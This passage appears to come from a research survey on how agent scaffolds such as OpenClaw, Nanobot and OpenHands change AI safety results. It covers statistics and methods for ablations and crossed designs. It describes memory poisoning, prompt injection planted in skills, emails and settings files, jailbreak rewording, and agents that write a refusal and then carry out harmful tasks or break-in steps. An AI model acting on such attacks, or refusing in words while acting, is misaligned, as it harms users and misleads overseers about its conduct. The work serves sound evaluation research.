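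Of the 34 test cases in the OpenClaw audit, 27 came from earlier benchmarks, with only small changes such as new file paths. The audit's six risk categories covered familiar problems such as deception, misunderstood requests and prompt injection. None covered skills or long-term memory, the features that set OpenClaw apart.

Several of these problems are older than the scaffolds. Researchers described indirect prompt injection in 2023, before SWE-agent or OpenHands existed. ToolEmu studied tool misuse by having GPT-4 imitate the output of 311 tools instead of running them. Groups without a scaffold could still study a risk by building a rough substitute, though the work was slower or less realistic.

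Memory attacks also predate OpenClaw. Of the seven benchmarks that Li and colleagues class as mainly about memory, five date from 2024 or 2025. One of them, AgentPoison, succeeded more than 80% of the time while corrupting less than 0.1% of an agent's stored material. Another, MINJA, planted false records through ordinary user requests, without direct access to the memory. OpenClaw moved this research towards files that an agent maintains for itself.

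Researchers have ignored some risks that were easy to test, which is another problem for the tools explanation. One is the loss of a safety warning when a scaffold shortens the conversation, as SWE-agent has done since 2024. A basic test needs little more than a warning, a long task and a check of what the agent does afterwards, but Li and colleagues found no benchmark for this in May 2026. Testing recovery isn't especially hard either. Bai and colleagues wrote 21 cases and ran them on existing scaffolds, using simulated services and a workspace they reset before each run.

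Chen and colleagues offer another explanation for some of the gaps. Nobody can measure whether an agent exceeds its declared permissions if the scaffold has no standard way to declare them, and a benchmark with single-session runs cannot detect memory that carries over between sessions. The tools do limit the research in these cases, but the missing part is as much an agreed definition or test procedure as software.

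Popularity and convenience affect which systems researchers choose. Pirch and colleagues sorted OpenClaw-style agents into four groups and tested the one with the most GitHub stars in each: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. Triedman and colleagues looked for systems that were both well known and quick to set up. Researchers also test some closed-source agents. According to Chen and colleagues, audits between April and September 2025 found exploitable weaknesses in Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Devin, as well as in open agents such as OpenHands.

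Some topics are probably also easier to publish than others. A successful attack gives a clear number, while researchers studying recovery have to define a proper repair before they can count anything. Chen and colleagues' collection contains 11 attack papers, 12 defence papers and 10 benchmarks, but only three audits and two papers on operations. This is consistent with a preference for results that are easy to publish, though it does not prove one. There is even less evidence about funding.

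The scaffolds seem to have influenced how researchers tested risks more than which risks they cared about. OpenClaw is the strongest exception, because some of its risks come from features that few earlier scaffolds had.

Better evidence would have to separate availability from popularity, for example by comparing open scaffolds that few people use with closed products that many people use. If availability matters more, the open scaffolds should attract more safety papers than their number of users would predict. CAMEL may be such a case, since attack studies still used it in 2025, but confirming this would require counting the papers and the users.

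Another test is to compare similar scaffolds that gain a feature at different times. Suppose one coding scaffold gains long-term memory in March and a similar one does not. If the availability of features affects which risks researchers study, papers on memory attacks should increase among groups that already used the first scaffold but not among users of the second. An increase in both would suggest a shared cause, such as a widely reported incident. Dated grant applications and project plans could also show whether a group chose its question before its software, which a published paper alone does not show.

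### Checking a scaffold before adopting it

A simple way to find omissions is to write the harm down as a chain of events and check whether the scaffold allows each one. For example, an agent might read a false company rule on Monday and follow it on Thursday. To cause harm this way, the agent has to read untrusted text, save the rule, keep it after the session ends, load it again on Thursday and have a tool that can do the damage.

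The original AgentDojo clears the memory after each task, which breaks the chain after the second step. Mini-SWE-agent can keep a file between runs if the container survives, but the researcher has to add code to load that file into the next prompt. OpenClaw supports the whole chain. A researcher who chose AgentDojo or mini-SWE-agent without checking might report that the model resisted the attack, when the attack could not have worked.

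The same check suggests some questions to ask about any scaffold:

- **Which untrusted material can reach the agent?** Web pages, emails, tool descriptions, skills, messages from other agents and set-up instructions are separate routes, and a test of one says little about the others.
- **What survives the end of a run?** The researcher should be able to keep the memory for a second session and also to erase it completely, or one test will contaminate the next.
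- **Can the agent change its own settings?** If the configuration file is outside its reach, the test cannot show whether a hostile instruction would make it weaken its own protections.
- **Can it install extensions during the test?** A local copy of a skill market is safer than the real one and does not change between runs.
- **Is there an approval step?** *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) notes that several agent frameworks have none built in, so the researcher may have to add one.
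- **What happens when the conversation gets too long?** The researcher needs to see which instructions the scaffold dropped, and when.
- **Can a test start after something has gone wrong?** Recovery tests need an environment that already contains a stolen password or a malicious skill, and a checker that can tell whether the agent removed it.
- **How much work would it take to repeat the test elsewhere?** *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* keeps its definitions of the attacks separate from OpenClaw's file locations. Moving to another agent that stores its state in files requires a new list of those files and new code to run the agent, but not a new set of attacks.

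If the answer to one of these questions rules out a risk, the paper should say so. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, recommends that a benchmark list the risks it excludes as well as those it covers, and state its assumptions about how people will use the system. A study on mini-SWE-agent might state that its setup has no web pages, no other agents, no approval step and no memory between runs.

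## Finding which part of a scaffold changes behaviour

The same model may refuse a harmful request in a chat window and carry it out inside a scaffold. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) measured this difference with BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks they first released in 2024. Each task has a chat version and a browser version. In one task, the chat user asks for an email that would persuade someone to share their social security number, while the browser agent has to write that email to a particular address on a mail website.

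In 47 of the tasks the agent produces and spreads harmful text, and in the other 53 the harm lies in a series of actions, such as repeatedly guessing a password. The group built 40 imitation websites to cover 77 tasks. The rest needed the real internet or demonstration sites, so the researchers watched those runs and could step in.

One study ran eight models as browser agents in OpenHands. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful tasks in chat and 74% as an agent. The table shows how often each agent attempted the tasks when asked plainly, and the total after people reworded the requests it had refused.

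| Model in OpenHands | Plain request | With human rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% | 65% |
| o1-mini | 24% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 70% |
| o1-preview | 13% | 63% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 11% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10% | 73% |

These are attempts, not successes. GPT-4o judged most of them and made some errors in both directions. The models differed a lot, and Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 lost the least of their caution when run as agents.

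Kumar and colleagues tested whether a long prompt or a set of tools could explain the gap, and neither was enough. When they put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens (word fragments) in front of the chat requests, only Gemini attempted noticeably more of them. They also gave the models dummy tools for sending emails and posting messages, and the models refused about as reliably as in ordinary chat. Some agents wrote "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request" and then carried on. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-5.1 browser agents often acted before they wrote a refusal.

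### Adding one component at a time

In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at the University of Maryland tried to find out which part of the scaffold changed the model's behaviour. They started with GPT-4o alone and added parts of OpenHands until they had the complete browser agent. They ran ten harmful requests from BrowserART three times each, for a total of 30 runs per version.

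People did most of the scoring. A run counted as a clear refusal if the agent declined at the outset and stopped, and as a soft refusal if it declined at some point but still took an action. The evaluators also recorded whether the agent produced a workable harmful plan and whether it completed the harm, which was possible only in versions connected to a browser.

| Version | Clear refusal | Harmful plan | Completed harm |
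|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 100% | 0% | not possible |
| + user's goal in the system prompt | 93.3% | 6.7% | not possible |
| + step-by-step actions | 73.3% | 26.7% | not possible |
| + event stream (complete agent) | 53.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Complete agent without goal paraphrasing | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Complete agent on real websites | 10.0% | 30.0% | 3.3% |

Browser agents often repeat the user's goal in the system prompt so that the model keeps track of it over many steps. Chiang and colleagues think that safety training rarely includes harmful requests in the system prompt, and that the model is therefore less likely to refuse them there.

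The next addition was a list of browser actions, with an instruction to choose them one at a time. Opening a form or filling in a subject line looks harmless by itself, so the model may lose track of what the steps accomplish together. If so, planning every action in advance should be safer. GPT-4o did refuse slightly more often when it had to plan this way, 83.3% of the time compared with 73.3% when it chose actions one at a time, but the difference is only three runs.

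Adding the event stream gave the model a record of its earlier actions and the pages it had seen. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt makes the harmful request harder to notice, that complicated pages distract the model, and that a changing page leads it to revise an earlier decision. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations. The Wikipedia test is evidence against the prompt-length explanation, at least for a page of that size. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that performance on agent tasks degrades markedly only from about 100,000 tokens of padding.

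With the event stream, GPT-4o refused in six fewer runs but produced a harmful plan in only two more runs.

In goal paraphrasing, a language model rewrites the user's request before the agent starts. Removing this step raised clear refusals by 13.3 points but left harmful plans and completed harm unchanged. In one published example, the user asked for an email to trick someone called Mike into revealing his social security number, and the rewritten goal was to visit the mail website and summarize what it offered. An agent given that goal has little to refuse and does no harm if it follows it. Paraphrasing may have prevented some refusals by making the request harmless in this way, in which case removing it would add refusals without reducing harm.

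### Real and mock websites

Chiang and colleagues expected mock websites to make the agent more willing to do harm, because it might realize that the site was fake. In its written reasoning, the agent sometimes described a page as a mock-up of Gmail. But it refused less often on the real websites, with clear refusals falling from 16 runs on the mock websites to three on the real ones, a drop of 43.3 percentage points.

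Seven of those 13 lost refusals correspond to new soft refusals, in which the agent declined at some point but also acted, often after a login error or after failing to find a button. Completed harm fell from ten runs to one, a drop of 30 points, probably because the real pages were too hard for the agent to operate.

The mock websites therefore made this agent look both more cautious and more able to do damage than it was on real ones. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) found a similar gap between attempted and completed harm in a simulated bank. In scenarios that required arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when the bank blocked such transfers, but completed one in 41% when the bank allowed them.

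The requests in the website comparison appear to have included a jailbreak prefix, a passage telling the agent that it was in a sandbox and that its actions affected nobody. If so, the agent had been told that its actions on the real websites were harmless too. The comparison is then weak evidence about whether recognizing a fake website changes what an agent does.

### How much thirty runs can show

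The event stream lowered clear refusals from 22 of 30 runs to 16 of 30, a drop of 20 points. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.733 × 0.267 / 30 + 0.533 × 0.467 / 30) ≈ 0.122

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way:

0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.122 = 0.20 ± 0.24

The true effect could be anything from a 44-point drop to a 4-point rise in refusals, so the experiment does not show that the event stream affects refusals.

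This calculation treats the 30 runs as independent. Like OpenAgentSafety's task variants, repeated runs of one request probably tend to give similar results. With only ten independent results, the margin would grow from 24 points to 41. Because both versions were given the same ten requests, a paired comparison should narrow the margin, but it needs the results for each request, and the published table gives only totals.

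The evidence for the other steps varies in strength. Putting the goal in the system prompt changed two runs, which could easily be chance. The drop from step-by-step actions is borderline. The drop on real websites is significant even under the harsher calculation, and the overall difference between GPT-4o alone and the complete agent is significant by a wider margin. The Maryland experiment is good evidence that the scaffold as a whole made GPT-4o less likely to refuse, but weak evidence about how much each component contributed.

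It also covers only one model, from August 2024, in one scaffold. GPT-4o had the highest attempt rate of the eight agents in BrowserART. If the same sequence had been run with Claude 3 Opus, there might have been very little to explain.

### Why the order of the steps matters

Chiang and colleagues also added the action instructions to GPT-4o without putting the goal in the system prompt. This gives four versions that can be compared directly:

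| Clear refusals | Goal only in the user's message | Goal also in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No action instructions | 100% | 93.3% |
| Step-by-step actions | 100% | 73.3% |

In the order they chose, the goal accounts for 6.7 points of the drop and the actions for 20. In the reverse order, the goal accounts for all 26.7 points and the actions for none. Neither order is more correct, because the two parts lowered refusals mainly in combination (a statistical interaction), and any way of dividing the 26.7 points is a convention. Averaging over both orders, for example, gives the goal 16.7 points and the actions 10.

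The group tested the event stream only as the last addition, so its effect without the other two is unknown. The paper describes the 73.3% version as having every component except the event stream, so that version presumably already used paraphrasing, which may have caused some of the earlier drop.

Removing parts one at a time from a complete agent can also mislead when the parts depend on each other. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), which measures ability and not safety, describes a scaffold with a ledger and a file of lessons from earlier runs. The ledger alone had no measurable effect on a small model's score, but the two together raised it by 0.076. Removing the ledger and the controls that depended on it lowered the score by 0.088, and removing the lessons lowered it by 0.049. These losses add up to 0.137, almost twice the gain from both parts together.

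Removing one component of a scaffold at a time can hide that component's effect. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), a research scaffold called STELLA raised one model's attack success rate from 2% to 54%. The rate was still 52% without external tools and 56% without memory. These results don't show that tools and memory are harmless, because either might be enough to keep the rate high while the other is missing. Removing a tool can also break the agent's workflow, and rewriting the instructions to repair it changes a second component.

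### Do newer models show the same pattern?

Models from 2025 and 2026 still refuse less when they have tools, but the size of the drop varies enormously. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, carried out the closest newer equivalent of the Maryland experiment. They gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in several forms, four of which appear here for half of the models:

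| Refusal rate | Ordinary chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Told to call a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Telling a model that it was an agent had no consistent effect. Making the tools visible lowered refusals in all eight models, even though the prompt told them to answer in prose. Part of the drop could come from a change in scoring, because an LLM judge scored the first two columns and a script that looked for tool calls scored the others.

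This conflicts with the earlier work, in which dummy tools or a list of actions had little effect on their own. The format of the tool descriptions may partly explain the difference. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a role description, then instructions for using tools, then the tool specifications. At each step they measured how well a model's internal activations separated harmful from harmless requests, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.927 in chat, 0.933 with the role description, 0.891 once the instructions were added, and 0.740 once the tool specifications were added. With neutral text of the same total length it scored 0.916, so length was not the main cause of the drop.

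They then rewrote the specifications from JSON, a structured format, into plain text with the same meaning, and the score recovered to 0.885. When they instead kept the JSON structure but replaced the meaningful words with nonsense, the score was only 0.776. This means the format caused most of the drop in this model's score.

The format effect does not hold everywhere. Pan and colleagues built a safeguard in which the model first judges whether a request is safe. They compared structured and plain-text specifications at that stage. Plain text raised Llama's refusal rate from 6.2% to 72.2% and Gemini 3.1 Flash's from 70.5% to 79.5%, but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's from 66.4% to 57.4%.

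*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on recent frontier models. The researchers tested 11 models that accept images on harmful questions about pictures, with and without tools such as zooming and text recognition. Every model refused less often with tools. The rate of failing to refuse rose by 2.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. These changes are much smaller than GPT-4o's in the Maryland experiment, but the tasks differ too much to compare directly.

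Takehi and colleagues also tested five commercial models with two prompts, each with and without tools. Tools raised failures by 3.8 points with a minimal prompt and 4.2 with a structured one, while changing the prompt made a difference of at most half a point. A fake zoom tool that returned the original picture raised failures as much as a real one, so the new visual information did not cause the increase.

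Their results give some support to the idea that a growing record of actions buries the request. Failures became more common as the number of tool calls increased, but the models chose how many calls to make, so the kind of request could explain both the calls and the failures. Inserting the original request and picture again just before the final answer was a better test, and it reduced failures by 7.6% on average. Repeating the goal in the system prompt seemed to have the opposite effect in the Maryland experiment, so where the request appears may matter more than how often it appears.

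The wording of the system prompt can affect behaviour more than any of these components. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) compared a neutral prompt with one that urged caution and one that encouraged tool use. Across the three prompts, the share of runs without a forbidden tool call ranged from 74% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 16% to 73% for GPT-5.2. Researchers who change the prompt while adding a component can therefore mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

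None of these studies repeats the Maryland sequence in OpenHands. Results from many models now support the general finding that a model refuses less as an agent than in chat, but the evidence for the specific claims about the goal's position and the event stream still comes mostly from GPT-4o.

### Running a sound ablation

1. **Check that every version works.** Each version of the scaffold should be able to complete harmless tasks of the same kind. Kumar and colleagues excluded a second scaffold, SeeAct, because its agents could not finish all ten of their harmless tasks.

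2. **Give each addition a matched control.** If a component adds 2,000 tokens to the prompt, the control should contain 2,000 tokens of neutral text. If it adds a tool, a dummy tool that returns nothing new shows whether the tool's output matters.

3. **Run the combinations.** Three components that can be on or off make eight versions, and running all eight reveals the interactions. With too many components for this, the researcher can add each one to the bare model and also remove each one from the complete agent. If the two results differ, that component depends on others. Safeguards need removing in pairs as well. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes three safeguards that each prevented the harm alone, so removing any one of them would have made it look useless.

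4. **Use many different requests.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 73% to 53%, a study needs roughly 90 independent requests per version. Running ten requests nine times each is not a substitute.

5. **Record refusals, attempts and completed harm separately, with one scoring method throughout.** The number of tool calls is also worth recording. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, encouraging DeepSeek V3.2 to use tools raised its share of safe runs from 21% to 50%, mainly because it then made fewer calls of any kind. Among runs with at least one call, the share rose only from 14% to 22%.

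6. **Choose the comparisons in advance and correct for their number.** Cartagena and Teixeira planned 18 and required a p-value below 0.05/18, or about 0.0028, for each. Sixteen passed. Because each configuration had three related runs, they repeated the analysis with one run per configuration, and 13 of the 16 still held.

7. **Repeat the result on a second model and, if possible, in a finished product.** Takehi and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Flash with Google's own tool-using version of it, whose tools they could not control. The failure rate rose from 33.1% to 48.2%, so the drop in refusals was not peculiar to the scaffold they had written themselves.

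## Separating the scaffold's effect from the model's

In HarnessRisk, the benchmark by Bai and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 47.7% of runs against Claude Opus 4.7 in the OpenClaw scaffold and in 12.6% of runs against GLM-5.2 in the Nanobot scaffold. Both the model and the scaffold differ between these results, so the comparison cannot show which of them made the difference. When GLM-5.2 also ran in OpenClaw, attacks succeeded in 54.7% of runs.

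A crossed design avoids this problem by running every model in every scaffold, on the same cases and in the same environment. The attack success rate of each combination then splits into four parts:

rate = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction

The model effect is the difference between a model's average score over all the scaffolds and the overall average. The scaffold effect is calculated the same way, using a scaffold's average over all the models. The interaction is what these two effects don't explain.

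Suppose that moving from one scaffold to another raises model A's rate from 20% to 40% and model B's from 30% to 50%. The scaffold adds 20 points to both, so there is no interaction. If B's rate instead falls from 30% to 10%, the scaffold's average effect is zero, even though it shifts each model's rate by 20 points and reverses which model is safer. A study that reported only averages would miss these changes.

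### OpenClaw and its relatives

OpenClaw's central component is the gateway, a program that keeps running between tasks. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, from Xidian University and the company China Unicom, describes how the gateway handles a message. The gateway receives the message from a web page or a chat service such as Telegram or WhatsApp and converts it to a standard format. It identifies the agent and conversation the message belongs to, checks whether the sender has access, and then runs the usual loop of model and tool calls. Finally, it returns the reply and saves the conversation, settings and logs on the local disk.

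*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills from plugins. A skill contains instructions that a careful model can decline to follow. A plugin is program code that the gateway loads into its own process, with all of the gateway's permissions. The code runs without passing through the model, so the model can't refuse it.

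Nanobot, a scaffold from HKUDS, is much smaller than OpenClaw but can also run commands, fetch web pages and read skill files. According to Pirch and colleagues, its built-in sandbox works only on Linux and is off by default. A paper that tests Nanobot should therefore state whether the sandbox was on.

Hermes comes from the AI company Nous Research. Bai and colleagues ran Hermes, Nanobot and OpenClaw as released, keeping each scaffold's system prompts, tools and ways of saving information. They wrote an adapter for each scaffold to send it the user's messages and convert its records to a common format. An experiment like this can show that the choice of scaffold matters, but not which feature is responsible.

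NemoClaw, which NVIDIA released in March 2026, is a wrapper around OpenClaw. It runs the agent inside a program called OpenShell, which restricts the agent's network connections and file access, and handles its calls to the model. NVIDIA's *How Do I Make Sure My Claw or Long‑Running Agent Is Secure* (2026) recommends this arrangement for giving agents explicit permission limits. Since the agent inside is still OpenClaw, comparing NemoClaw with OpenClaw mostly shows the effect of the restrictions.

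### Four models in three scaffolds

HarnessRisk has 128 cases. In each one, the user sends three messages about an ordinary job, and an attacker has planted an instruction in material that the agent will read. For example, the user asks for a searchable index of some documents and a summary of three policy topics. The job's settings file contains instructions to store an access token as plain text and to share the index with the whole workspace. The attack succeeds if the agent writes either setting into the configuration, regardless of the quality of the summary.

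Bai and colleagues ran four models in all three scaffolds. They ran each combination on every case three times, for a planned total of 384 runs. GPT-5.4 judged the runs, and on a sample of 360 its verdicts on attack success matched rule-based checks 89.7% of the time.

| Attack success rate | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% | 52.2% |
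| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% | 30.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% | 67.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% | 24.3% |
| Scaffold average | 55.2% | 33.0% | 42.4% | 43.5% |

The averages are enough to work out how much of the variation goes with the model and how much with the scaffold. The total variation is the sum of the squared distances between the twelve rates and the overall average of 43.5:

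total = Σ (rate − 43.5)² ≈ 5,372

model = 3 × Σ (model average − 43.5)² ≈ 3,544

scaffold = 4 × Σ (scaffold average − 43.5)² ≈ 995

remainder = 5,372 − 3,544 − 995 ≈ 833

The multipliers are there because each model average covers three rates and each scaffold average covers four. Dividing by the total gives about 66% for the model, 19% for the scaffold and 16% for the remainder, which contains the interaction and random noise.

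Very little of the remainder is run-to-run noise. Attack success rates typically varied by about 3.4 points between the three repeats, so an average over three repeats has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Noise of that size would produce a remainder of roughly 23, and the actual remainder is 833. The models therefore responded differently to the scaffolds, at least on these 128 cases.

GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw is an example of the interaction between model and scaffold. The model's average is 30.4%, and OpenClaw's average is 11.7 points above the overall average, so adding the two effects gives a predicted rate of about 42%, but the actual rate was 54.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate was unexpectedly high in Hermes, at 65.4% compared with a predicted 51%.

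The safest model also changes from one scaffold to another. MiniMax M3 had the lowest rate in OpenClaw and Hermes, but GLM-5.2 had the lowest in Nanobot, less than half of MiniMax M3's. GLM-5.2's rate was more than four times as high in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. In one case, it released newly changed credentials in OpenClaw but rejected the same request in Nanobot.

A scaffold can also look safe because its agents get less done. This may explain part of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's low rate in Nanobot, where it completed 80.0% of the users' tasks, compared with 94.5% in OpenClaw. It can't explain much of GLM-5.2's low rate, since that model completed 92.9% in Nanobot and 95.3% in OpenClaw. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 pointed out a specific risk in 92.2% of its runs and often carried out the attack anyway, so it didn't simply overlook the attacks.

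Which scaffold is safer for GLM-5.2 depends on the measure. Attacks succeeded less often in Nanobot than in Hermes, but they left a lasting change, such as a false entry in memory, in 18.8% of Nanobot runs and 4.0% of Hermes runs. Some of this gap may come from differences in how much of each scaffold's saved information the judge could see.

#### How far the shares can be trusted

The comparison with OpenClaw has a serious flaw. Bai and colleagues ran OpenClaw at its lowest thinking setting, which limits how much the model reasons before it acts, and left the other reasoning controls at the providers' defaults. OpenClaw's high rates could come from the scaffold, the reduced reasoning, or both.

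Leaving OpenClaw out removes this problem. With only Nanobot and Hermes, the shares become 82% for the model, 5% for the scaffold and 12% for the remainder. GLM-5.2's rate still nearly doubles between those two scaffolds, from 12.6% to 23.8%, but the fourfold difference is not reliable evidence of a scaffold's own effect.

The shares of variance also depend on which models are in the experiment. Without Kimi K2.6, which did badly everywhere, the model's share falls from 66% to 46%, the scaffold's rises to 24% and the remainder's to 30%. The scaffold's share will be large if an experiment compares similar models in very different scaffolds, and small if it does the opposite. David Gringras at Harvard, for instance, found a much smaller scaffold share with different scaffolds and tests.

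### How many cases a comparison needs

A gap as wide as GLM-5.2's is easy to detect, but many reported scaffold effects are much smaller. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that assist with professional work such as finance, law and software engineering. An attacker planted text in a skill file, an email or a web page, and the agent encountered it during a conversation of up to 64 turns. The researchers ran each case three times and counted the majority outcome.

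Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an attack success rate of 40.0% in OpenClaw, 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. Wei and colleagues conclude that the choice of scaffold alone shifts the rate by 8.6 points. They tested four other models only in OpenClaw, so the results do not show whether changing the scaffold would affect those models in the same way.

The benchmark has 120 cases. If all of them ran in both OpenClaw and Nanobot, the standard error of the 8.6-point gap is

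√(0.400 × 0.600 / 120 + 0.486 × 0.514 / 120) ≈ 0.064

and the 95% interval is

0.086 ± 1.96 × 0.064 = 0.086 ± 0.125

The true difference could be anything from 4 points in Nanobot's favour to 21 points in OpenClaw's, so the results are consistent with either a large scaffold effect or none.

Wei and colleagues may not have tested Nanobot and NemoClaw on all 120 cases. They report 2,520 runs in total, which matches 120 cases, seven combinations and three repeats. However, with 40 cases for each of the three kinds of attack, every percentage should be a multiple of 2.5. This holds for the OpenClaw figures but not for Nanobot's 33.3% on web attacks or NemoClaw's 58.3% on skill attacks. All the figures for Nanobot and NemoClaw fit 24 cases per kind of attack, which would make 72 cases per scaffold, with overall results of 35 out of 72 for Nanobot and 33 out of 72 for NemoClaw.

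With 72 cases in Nanobot, the interval widens to about −6 to +23 points, and the mix of professions might also differ. Each of the five professions supplies eight cases for each kind of attack, so 24 cases per kind could mean that only three professions ran. Attacks on agents that manage computer infrastructure succeeded nearly twice as often as attacks on legal assistants, so a different mix could produce an 8.6-point gap even if the scaffold had no effect. The results for each case would settle both questions.

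In OpenClaw, malicious skills worked better than malicious emails against Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Nanobot the order reversed, with emails succeeding in 62.5% of cases and skills in 50.0%. If there were 24 cases of each, the Nanobot gap is 15 successes against 12, and a difference of three cases is too small to show that Nanobot makes an agent more vulnerable to malicious emails.

Differences between models in the same benchmark are much more certain. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.1's rate was 75.0%, 35 points above Claude Sonnet 4.6's. With 120 cases per model, the confidence interval for that gap is about 12 points either way.

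To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8.6 points, a study with separate sets of cases needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.400 × 0.600 + 0.486 × 0.514) / 0.086² ≈ 520

cases per scaffold. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. Repeats of the same 120 cases do not count towards that number.

Detecting an interaction between scaffold and model takes still more cases. To show that a scaffold shifts one model's score by 8.6 points more than another's, a study has to compare two differences, each with its own error. That takes roughly 1,040 cases for each of the four combinations of scaffold and model.

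Running the same cases in both scaffolds can reduce these numbers considerably, because the researcher can then look only at the cases where the outcomes differ. Suppose the outcomes differ in 18 of 120 cases, and the attack succeeds only in Nanobot in 14 of them and only in OpenClaw in 4. The gap is 8.3 percentage points, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The same gap would be inconclusive if the outcomes differed in 50 cases. A paper on scaffold effects should therefore publish the outcome of every case in every scaffold.

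The environment has to stay fixed throughout. In one ClawSafety experiment, Wei et al. replaced the names of the user's colleagues with job titles and left the attacks unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked all 40 planted secrets with the names but only 19 with the job titles. That drop is far larger than the apparent difference between the scaffolds, and it came from a detail that a researcher could easily change while moving the test to a new scaffold.

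### The same model in two versions of OpenClaw

The Xidian study tested six products from the OpenClaw family with 205 requests for steps in a computer break-in, such as scanning a network, stealing passwords or deleting files. Most products ran with different models. QClaw, for example, had a success rate of about 55% with Claude Sonnet 4, but without a run of Claude Sonnet 4 in another product, nobody can tell how much of that is due to QClaw.

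One pair does share a model. Kimi K2.5 ran in ordinary OpenClaw and in KimiClaw, a hosted service that Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, built around OpenClaw:

| Kimi K2.5, successful attacks | OpenClaw | KimiClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral movement | 1 of 12 (8%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Running malicious commands | 0 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Obtaining attack tools and resources | 2 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Sending data out | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
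| All 13 categories | 50 of 205 (24%) | 84 of 205 (41%) |

Lateral movement means moving from one computer to others on the same network. In KimiClaw, the agent used a password tool to try to log in to other servers. Twelve requests is a small sample, and with 13 categories a few large gaps could arise by chance. The overall difference of about 17 points is more reliable, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 26.

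Changing the model made less difference than changing the product. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 mini complied with 40 of the 205 requests and Kimi K2.5 with 50. The two models' overall compliance rates were within 5 percentage points of each other, while the gap between the two products was more than three times as large.

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* attributes the gap to the framework, suggesting that KimiClaw carries tasks through more steps and places fewer limits on tools. This is plausible, but nobody tested it by switching those features on and off. KimiClaw can also run in Moonshot's cloud, where the machine, the network and the agent's permissions may differ from those of a local installation. The comparison may therefore measure the environment's effect as well as the scaffold's.

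KimiClaw also has a filter that OpenClaw lacks, which stops its web page from sending messages that contain certain terms, such as the location of the system's password file. Blocked requests never reach the model, so they can't show whether Kimi K2.5 would have complied. The filter could explain some of KimiClaw's better results, though the study does not count how many requests were blocked.

### A scaffold with stronger protections

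Niu and colleagues tested every combination of five models and three scaffolds on their benchmark, SafeClawArena. Its 406 tasks cover four kinds of attack: malicious extensions, tampering with memory or settings, leaks of confidential data, and indirect prompt injection. They planted fake passwords with unique markers and used a program, not an LLM judge, to search the agent's replies, messages, memory and logs for them.

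SeClaw, the third scaffold alongside OpenClaw and NemoClaw, is a slimmer version of OpenClaw with added protections. It runs in a container, inspects skills and memory, and checks inputs and outputs.

| Attack success rate | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
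| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |
| Scaffold average | 53.5% | 51.7% | 34.9% |

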